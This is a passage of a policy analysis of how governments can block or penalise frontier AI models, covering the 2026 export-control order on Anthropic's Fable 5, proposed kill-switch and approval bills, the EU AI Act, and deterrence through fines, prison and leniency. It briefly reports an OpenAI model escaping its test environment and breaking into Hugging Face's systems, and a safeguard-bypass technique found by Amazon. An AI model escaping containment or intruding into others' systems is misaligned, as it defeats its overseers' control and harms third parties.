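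The government relaxed the ban in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and the company restored access the next day, beginning with its own services. It said Fable 5 would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

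Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future releases and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

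Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How each side justified itself

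David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented the order as a reluctant last resort. In his account, as summarised by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the weakness made a cyber weapon operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

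Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

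Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments.

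The public evidence favours Anthropic on the size of the danger. Anthropic had a stake in its comparison with other models, but the government published no test results to contradict it. Anthropic also says that the Center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter. Sacks's account is stronger on conduct, because a regulator has good reason to worry about a developer that refuses a request to pause while officials investigate.

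### Fast orders without published criteria

The order came three days after the models' release and took effect the same evening. By comparison, S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days for a review, and prosecutors took about ten months to bring charges over the Super Micro shipments. An "is informed" letter requires no public consultation. Kessler testified that it also doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

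Much of the speed came from Anthropic's circumstances. The company is American, kept the models under its control and obeyed at once. Officials also knew that the models existed, which they might not if a firm had trained one in secret. The order was only a partial ban. American employees could have kept using both models inside the company, and the reported terms did not stop further training. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Transformer argues that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The same letter might be much less effective against a firm with good identity checks.

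Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria it would use to lift the ban. Lutnick lifted the ban twelve days later without setting criteria for imposing it again.

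Officials have a reason to avoid precise criteria. A developer can tune its model to pass a published test, and a list of dangers written in advance will miss new ones. But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish what kinds of evidence count and who weighs them. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting one possible standard, which would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

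- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little skill an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find it.

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's evidence is right. Anthropic has an interest in a standard that treats most such findings as minor, so a regulator would want to set the scale itself.

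The lack of notice also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Customers had built products on Fable 5, and defenders had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Spencer Fane advises companies to require AI suppliers to show they can switch customers to another model. A regulator could also reduce the damage by ordering a developer to redirect requests to an older approved model instead of cutting off the service.

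### The June 2026 executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a framework through which developers could volunteer models for government examination. The tests would have a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, the government would get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted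 partners, and would help choose those partners.

Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had nonetheless created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The essay carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that GPT-5.6 went to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned.

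Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and possibly worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes drug-style approval, but points out that an agency created by Congress would have to give reasons and allow appeals. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicts more mildly that review periods and lists of trusted partners could become something companies feel they have to accept.

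The administration is right that the arrangement is legally voluntary. The executive order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and the licence requirement for Fable 5 came from export control law. But Kessler's testimony makes it hard to call the arrangement voluntary in practice. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

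Londoño goes further and concludes that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch and still lost access. It better supports the view that going through the voluntary process does not protect a company. The government had a veto in June 2026, but it had no approval regime in Carpenter and Ezell's sense because testing was not mandatory.

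### Powers that Congress is considering

Several proposals would replace this improvised veto with a statutory one. They differ mainly in who decides and what the decision-maker must establish first.

| Power | Status | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| House "kill switch" bill | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
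| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Federal government, with details unsettled | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Power available since August 2026 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House bill soon after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to build a means of shutting down their most powerful models and obey an emergency order to use it, with heavy daily fines for refusal. Requiring the shutdown mechanism in advance makes such an order easier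 to enforce, because a firm could not claim that it needed weeks to work out how to comply. The bill leaves the most disputed questions, which companies, models and incidents it covers, for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide later.

The Senate draft came from talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted that the senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

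Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block anything, whereas the Senate plan would let the government act first and leave a company to sue. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

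Having to go to court first need not cause much delay. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. Proving that harm is imminent would be much harder. A model that helps people design biological weapons might lead to no attack for a year, and on any given day the government might be unable to show that one was close. The weakness in Fable 5, as Anthropic describes it, would almost certainly not have met this standard.

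Neither the House bill nor Anthropic's draft, as reported, would let the government stop a model just because the developer had never sought permission. Lack of permission is the most useful ground for enforcing an approval rule, because it lets the regulator act without months of argument between experts about whether the model is dangerous.

### The European Union's power to restrict or recall

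The AI Act already lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a product under EU law means stopping its further supply, while recalling an AI system means getting it back from existing users or disabling it.

The procedure resembles the five steps of an approval law. After investigating, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Lutnick did much the same with Anthropic, but without a written procedure. Otherwise, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. The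 developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted or recalled a model. It is hard to conclude much from four months, especially as the Commission would probably try dialogue first, possibly in private.

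A European order would also cover only the European market. A developer could comply by blocking European customers while continuing to sell the model elsewhere and use it internally in California.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June order's legal weakness was that Lutnick banned more than export law covers. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, without ever receiving the model's parameters or code.

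Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release. The export control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay replies that compiled software is a close parallel, since the rule on releases to foreigners exempts it even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort.

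Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That could justify controlling particular answers, but to ban all use, the government would also have to prove that Anthropic's filters could not block them. He finds the legal basis plausible on its face but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought existing law did not cover it.

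No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Congress has exempted decisions under that statute from the usual law on court review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials went beyond their powers or broke the Constitution. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral.

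In November the Bureau of Industry and Security formally cancelled the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the parameters of advanced models on the list of export-controlled items. It announced the cancellation in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The government had never enforced the rule, but without it, the government would probably have to rely on an individual letter again to issue another order like June's.

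Mark and Scher (2025) expected this kind of difficulty in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that an AI approval regime needs a new statute, because American courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. They also warn that the ordinary procedure for making regulations may be too slow for AI. Congress could deal with both problems by writing the veto and its main grounds into the statute and leaving only technical details, such as test methods, to the regulator.

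### Free speech and the right to a hearing

A developer could also argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment right to free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning bans before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for his encryption software, and a federal judge held that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

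Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but not the model's parameters. Parameters resemble compiled code, which instructs a machine rather than a reader. Even if a court disagreed, they expect it to uphold approval rules as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

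That argument depends heavily on the safeguards. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The June letter would probably fail the same test if a court applied it to AI models, since Lutnick set no time limit and never went before a judge. The two successive reviews in S. 5616 might also have been too slow. Anthropic's proposal to require a court decision first would fit the test best.

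The Constitution also guarantees due process when the government takes someone's property, and Spencer Fane criticises the terms of the June settlement for offering no notice, hearing or appeal. The hearing does not always have to come first. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's health inspectors to seize poultry they judged rotten before holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The government could reasonably treat a model that was helping attackers break into hospitals the same way, but not a model with only a minor flaw that other models share.

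Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to approval rules, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An approval law makes this easier, because a firm that has never received permission to release a model has little to lose legally when the regulator tells it to wait. Anthropic had already released a lawful product and had paying customers, which gave it a much stronger claim to be heard.

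### Political retaliation

When the Fable order came, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Earlier in 2026, it had stopped working with the company and labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that this was likely illegal retaliation under the First Amendment, according to a commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*. When the export controls followed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they proved the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

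Some evidence counts against a purely political motive. The warning came from Amazon, which profits when Anthropic does well. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, although it made that request before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Such a loose standard could cover a security flaw or a political disagreement, so the public cannot tell which one mattered.

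Anthropic still wants the government to have the power to block models. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on 12 June, the company again supported this power under a transparent and fair statutory process.

To make retaliation harder, a statute could require the regulator to run the same test on every model of similar ability, so that a company singled out could point to its rivals' results. It could also require written reasons, with secret evidence going to a judge, and give the decision to officials whom the president cannot easily dismiss. The last protection is the least certain, because the Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to remove the heads of agencies. All of these protections would take time,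 so emergency orders would need an exception, perhaps one that expires after 14 days unless a court extends it.

These protections would do less against favouritism, because a company that loses access to its market will sue, but one that receives an undeserved approval has no reason to. The law could require the regulator to publish a summary of the test results behind each approval and let outside researchers or state governments challenge the approval.

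## Fines, prison and the arithmetic of deterrence

An order to halt an unapproved model only takes away what the firm was not entitled to, so breaking the rule can still be worth the risk. Suppose the model would earn a firm $2 billion, and the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it before it earns anything. On average, the firm still gains $1 billion by breaking the rule, minus the cost of training. To deter a firm that reasons this way, the law has to add a punishment.

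### Becker's model

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a decision in which the offender weighs the gain against the likely punishment. In the simplest version, a firm cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Let G be its gain from the violation, p the probability that the government catches and punishes it, and F the fine. The law deters the firm when

p × F > G.

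To deter a violation, the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment, has to exceed the gain. If the gain is $2 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. At 10 per cent, it has to exceed $20 billion.

A gain of $2 billion is realistic for a leading developer. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. An unapproved model that raised revenue of that size by 12 per cent for one quarter would bring in about $2 billion before costs.

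The formula assumes that a firm keeps its gain even after the regulator catches it. If the regulator also takes the model away before it has earned anything, the firm profits only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

p × F > (1 − p) × G.

Confiscation reduces the necessary fine from $4 billion to $2 billion when the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, but only from $20 billion to $18 billion when it is 10 per cent. It therefore makes the most difference where detection is already likely. Confiscation is also never complete, because the firm's engineers will remember what they learned from a model after the regulator deletes it.

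Delay also weakens a fine. If a firm expects to earn 15 per cent a year on its money, a $4 billion fine paid after five years of appeals costs it about $2 billion in today's terms. With a 50 per cent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is then $1 billion, half of what the violation is worth.

Becker noticed that inspectors are expensive, whereas a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. A government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If the fine for either a late report or a secret training run takes everything a firm has, a firm that has missed a reporting deadline has nothing more to lose by training in secret. An approval law needs small penalties for small breaches so that firms still have a reason to avoid large ones.

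### How layers of detection combine

A regulator can raise p by using several methods at once. Suppose that chip records have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret run, power data a 30 per cent chance and informants a 50 per cent chance. If the three work independently, the run stays hidden only when all of them fail:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 79 per cent.

A fine of just over $2.5 billion would then deter a $2 billion violation, provided that detection always led to punishment.

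The three methods might instead miss the same runs. If informants would expose every run that chip records or power data could reveal, those two sources add nothing. The combined chance is then 50 per cent, and the necessary fine goes back up to $4 billion.

The true figure is probably between these two, and violators will try to push it towards the lower one. For example, a firm that trains on lawfully bought chips in its own declared data centre evades both the chip register and the search for hidden buildings. Regulators gain more from combining methods with different weaknesses. A sealed power meter works even if every employee stays loyal to the firm, and an informant can report a training run whose power use the firm has disguised.

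Detecting a run does not guarantee that the firm will be punished. If three independent methods detect 79 per cent of violations, but the regulator proves its case and survives any appeals in only 60 per cent of those, p is 47 per cent and the necessary fine is about $4.2 billion.

### Penalties in current laws and bills

No American or European law in force requires permission to train a frontier model, so the closest existing penalties are for breaking rules on reporting, safety and exports.

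| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking the firm's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Missing reports, false statements |
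| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of a developer's duties, refusing documents or access, ignoring an order |
| US export control law | In force | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations; civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 if that is more | Exporting without a required licence |
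| S. 2938 | Bill | At least $1 million per day | Refusing to take part in federal evaluation, or deploying a model without complying |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Bill | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the firm | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI |

The California and New York bills both originally set higher maximum fines. California lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Fines under the law depend on the severity of the violation (California Legislature, *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). In New York, an amendment reduced both maximum fines by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York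 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and said the governor had pressed for lower penalties. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures.

California had earlier considered fines that grow with the size of a training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 1047, a bill that would have set penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, so the fines would have been at most $14 million and $42 million. They would have risen with the cost of training but not with the revenue from a successful model.

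### The same fines measured against revenue

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in one quarter comes to about $185 million a day, so the largest possible fine under SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue.

S. 2938, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", but sets no upper limit and doesn't explain how a court should choose a higher figure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the amount high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That was more plausible when the senators introduced the bill in September 2025, because $1 million a day would have taken nearly 7 per cent of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue that quarter. A year later, the same fine would take about half of one per cent of its quarterly revenue. At the minimum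 rate, a violator would need almost 11 years to accumulate a $4 billion fine.

The European Union's percentage only partly avoids this problem, because it applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. If Anthropic's turnover were $17 billion in every quarter of a year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. If every quarter instead matched the third quarter of 2025, it would be $168 million. A developer growing that fast could profit from a violation this year and pay a fine based on last year's much lower turnover.

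### Prison and dissolution in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with an approval regime for less extreme systems, and does not rely on fines. It would pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

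Sanders and Casar apply the penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or get around the pauses and prohibitions, so prosecutors could bring charges before a model is finished. They describe 20 years in prison as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a 20-year maximum for supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but anyone who takes part in making a nuclear weapon without authority faces at least 25 years. Export control law is a closer match, since its maximum is also 20 years.

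For companies, the bill prescribes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. In Becker's terms, F becomes everything the company owns. This penalty would deter almost any firm that believed a court would impose it.

Courts have reason to hesitate before dissolving an AI developer. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs or moved to rivals. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to revive the business. Dissolving an AI developer would also leave its chips and model files behind, and someone would have to secure them before creditors sold them. The bill partly addresses this by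 having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the current bill will have lapsed by then, and any successor would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

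### Why a large fine may still fail

A fine cannot take more than a firm has. Suppose a start-up with $300 million spends $140 million renting chips for an illegal training run. It has $160 million left when the regulator acts, so a $4 billion fine costs it no more than a $160 million one. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A large developer can put itself in the same position by running the project through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law makes the parent company liable. Mining regulators deal with this by requiring companies to deposit cleanup money before they dig, and an approval law could require a similar deposit from firms that rent or buy large clusters.

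It is also hard to set the fine, F, when nobody knows the gain, G. A firm may believe that the first company to reach some capability will win most of the market, or that its model will speed up the building of the next one. A founder who expects a 5 per cent chance of a $1 trillion business values that chance at $50 billion, so an expected penalty of several billion would not deter them, even if the regulator did not share their belief.

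Becker's formula compares the fine with the firm's gain, but an approval regime exists because a model might cause other people damage far beyond that gain. An epidemic started with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay, and no fine could undo the deaths. The law therefore has to punish unapproved training or release in itself, before anyone is harmed.

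Firms can also negotiate fines down, since a regulator facing years of litigation may accept a fraction of the maximum, and investors know this. In July 2019, Facebook's shares rose on news that it would pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations. It was the largest privacy fine in history, equal to about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, but investors had feared worse. If an AI developer expects to settle a $4 billion fine for 30 per cent of that amount, it will count only $1.2 billion when deciding whether to comply.

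### How much regulators collect

European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act's ceiling for general-purpose models. Ireland's regulator handles many of the largest cases because Meta, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters there. Between 2020 and early 2026 it imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half of one per cent. The companies have appealed against most of the large fines, and a fine in Ireland is not payable until a court confirms it. Much of the money may eventually be paid, but the companies can use it until then.

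American export control cases usually end in settlements, which bring in money sooner. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. The Commerce Department estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's formula, such a fine would deter a similar company only if it thought it had at least a roughly even chance of being caught. Seagate could also pay in quarterly instalments over five years, which lowered the fine's real cost.

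An approval law could copy parts of both systems. It could set fines as a percentage of current revenue and require a violator to pay the full amount into a court-controlled account before appealing. The firm would get the money back with interest if it won, but it could not use the appeal to delay payment. Courts would probably insist on exceptions for firms that could not raise the money.

### Loss of licences, chips and cloud access

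For an established developer, losing permission to sell can cost far more than any fine in the table. If half of Anthropic's revenue depended on its newest model, a 90-day suspension would put about $8.3 billion at risk. The actual loss would be smaller, since many customers would accept an older model, but it would begin immediately instead of after an appeal.

The same suspension would disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices that had done nothing wrong. The more customers depend on a developer, the less likely a regulator is to suspend its licence, and the developer knows this. Suspending only the right to release new models would spare existing customers and still hurt a firm whose rivals kept improving. Neither kind of suspension threatens a firm that never applied for a licence.

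The risk of losing a licence can also give outside auditors a business reason to resist a developer's request for a favourable report. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

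Cutting off supplies works against unlicensed firms too, and can threaten a company more than a large fine does. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE agreed in 2017 to pay up to $1.19 billion for illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. A year later the Commerce Department found that, despite the penalty, ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from selling it parts for seven years. Within four weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations.

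However, a penalty that can destroy a major company invites lobbying to remove it. President Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf, and the department lifted the ban in July 2018 after the company paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order forbidding chip sellers and cloud providers to do business with it. A firm that rents its computing power would have to stop within days. A firm that owns 100,000 chips could carry on for years, though it would gradually fall behind competitors with newer hardware, so the regulator would also need a court order to seize or disconnect the chips.

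### Penalties for individuals

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who ordered an illegal run may keep the promotion and share options it brought. If managers are personally liable, a 10 per cent chance of five years in prison may deter one who would risk $4 billion of shareholders' money.

Prosecutors often convict engineers and middle managers before the people above them. Volkswagen's emissions fraud cost the company more than €30 billion worldwide, and American courts sent two employees to prison, an engineer for 40 months and a compliance manager for seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, who stayed in Germany. An approval law could make it easier to charge senior managers by requiring a named executive to certify each large training run. American law already requires executives to certify financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies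 a false one faces up to 20 years in prison.

Bans on working in the field are less severe and easier to impose. American drug regulation provides a close precedent. In the late 1980s investigators found that makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA staff and falsified test data, and that one company had submitted a rival's brand-name product for testing in place of its own copy. In 1992 Congress responded by permanently barring people convicted of felonies connected with drug approval from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application.

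A similar ban would be a severe penalty for AI researchers, because few employers outside the field can offer them comparable pay or computing power. It would also deprive a violator of the people it needs to try again. Regulators would have to define the field narrowly, since many ordinary jobs now involve AI, and the ban would do less to deter someone willing to move abroad.

### Leniency for firms that confess

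Once a firm has broken the rule, a severe penalty gives it a reason to keep hiding the violation. Leniency offers it a cheaper way out. If R is the reduced fine for confessing, a firm that cares only about money will confess when

R < p × F.

The offer must not make violations profitable, so the reduced fine R also has to exceed the gain G. With a gain of $2 billion, a 50 per cent chance of punishment and a $5 billion fine, any reduced fine between $2 billion and $2.5 billion meets both conditions. If the full fine were $4 billion, no reduced fine would meet both. The firm would also have to surrender the model, and the offer should end once an investigation begins.

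Competition authorities rely heavily on leniency. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses and cooperates. The economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels discovered rose when the policy began and later fell below its earlier level. This is the pattern to expect if confessions first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although Miller could not observe undetected cartels.

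Unlike a cartel, which involves several companies that distrust each other, a secret training run may involve only one developer. That developer still depends on managers, chip brokers and perhaps a cloud provider, each of whom could face charges. Offering immunity to the first of them to come forward would start a similar race to confess, and could be combined with rewards for informants who took no part in the offence.

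### Certainty against severity

In Becker's simplest model, a 50 per cent chance of a $4 billion fine deters just as well as a 10 per cent chance of a $20 billion one. But when the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on actual offenders in 2013, he found that the likelihood of being caught deters crime much more reliably than long sentences do. Most of that research concerns street crime, whose perpetrators often act on impulse and seldom know the exact penalty, whereas a company planning a $140 million training run has lawyers who know it.

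Evidence about companies is thinner. In 2014 Sally Simpson and colleagues combined the available studies of corporate crime and found that most individual measures had no statistically significant effect, while combinations did. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found a clearer effect among American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined one mill for water pollution, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds, mainly because other mills changed their behaviour. Warnings and other actions without a fine had no detectable effect. The mills already knew that fines existed, so a fine on one mill seems to have raised the others' estimate of their own chance of being fined.

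However, in a laboratory experiment published in 2012, the economist Lana Friesen found that increasing the fine for breaking a rule deterred participants more than an equivalent increase in the chance of inspection. Becker's theory predicts this for people who dislike risk and the opposite for people who enjoy it. The founders of AI companies have bet their careers on an uncertain technology, so they may enjoy risk.

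The risk of punishing innocent firms is a stronger reason to prefer certainty of punishment over larger fines. Suppose an innocent firm has a 1 per cent chance of being convicted. Its expected loss is $40 million if the fine is $4 billion, but $200 million if the fine is $20 billion. The latter is more than the price of renting chips for the entire training run, and a cautious firm might abandon lawful work near the threshold to avoid the risk. Better inspections, unlike higher fines, make wrongful convictions less likely and raise the chance of catching a real violator.

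Inspections are also cheap compared with the sums at stake. A hundred inspectors at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year. If they raised the chance of punishment from 40 to 50 per cent, the fine needed to deter a violation worth $2 billion would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion.

### Objections to prison for recklessness

The superintelligence bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which Reason counts among the bill's main faults. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Critics worry that after an accident, a jury will find almost any risk unjustifiable. Developers often cannot predict what a model can do until they have trained it, so an executive at a company with a valid federal charter might face prison over a capability that nobody intended.

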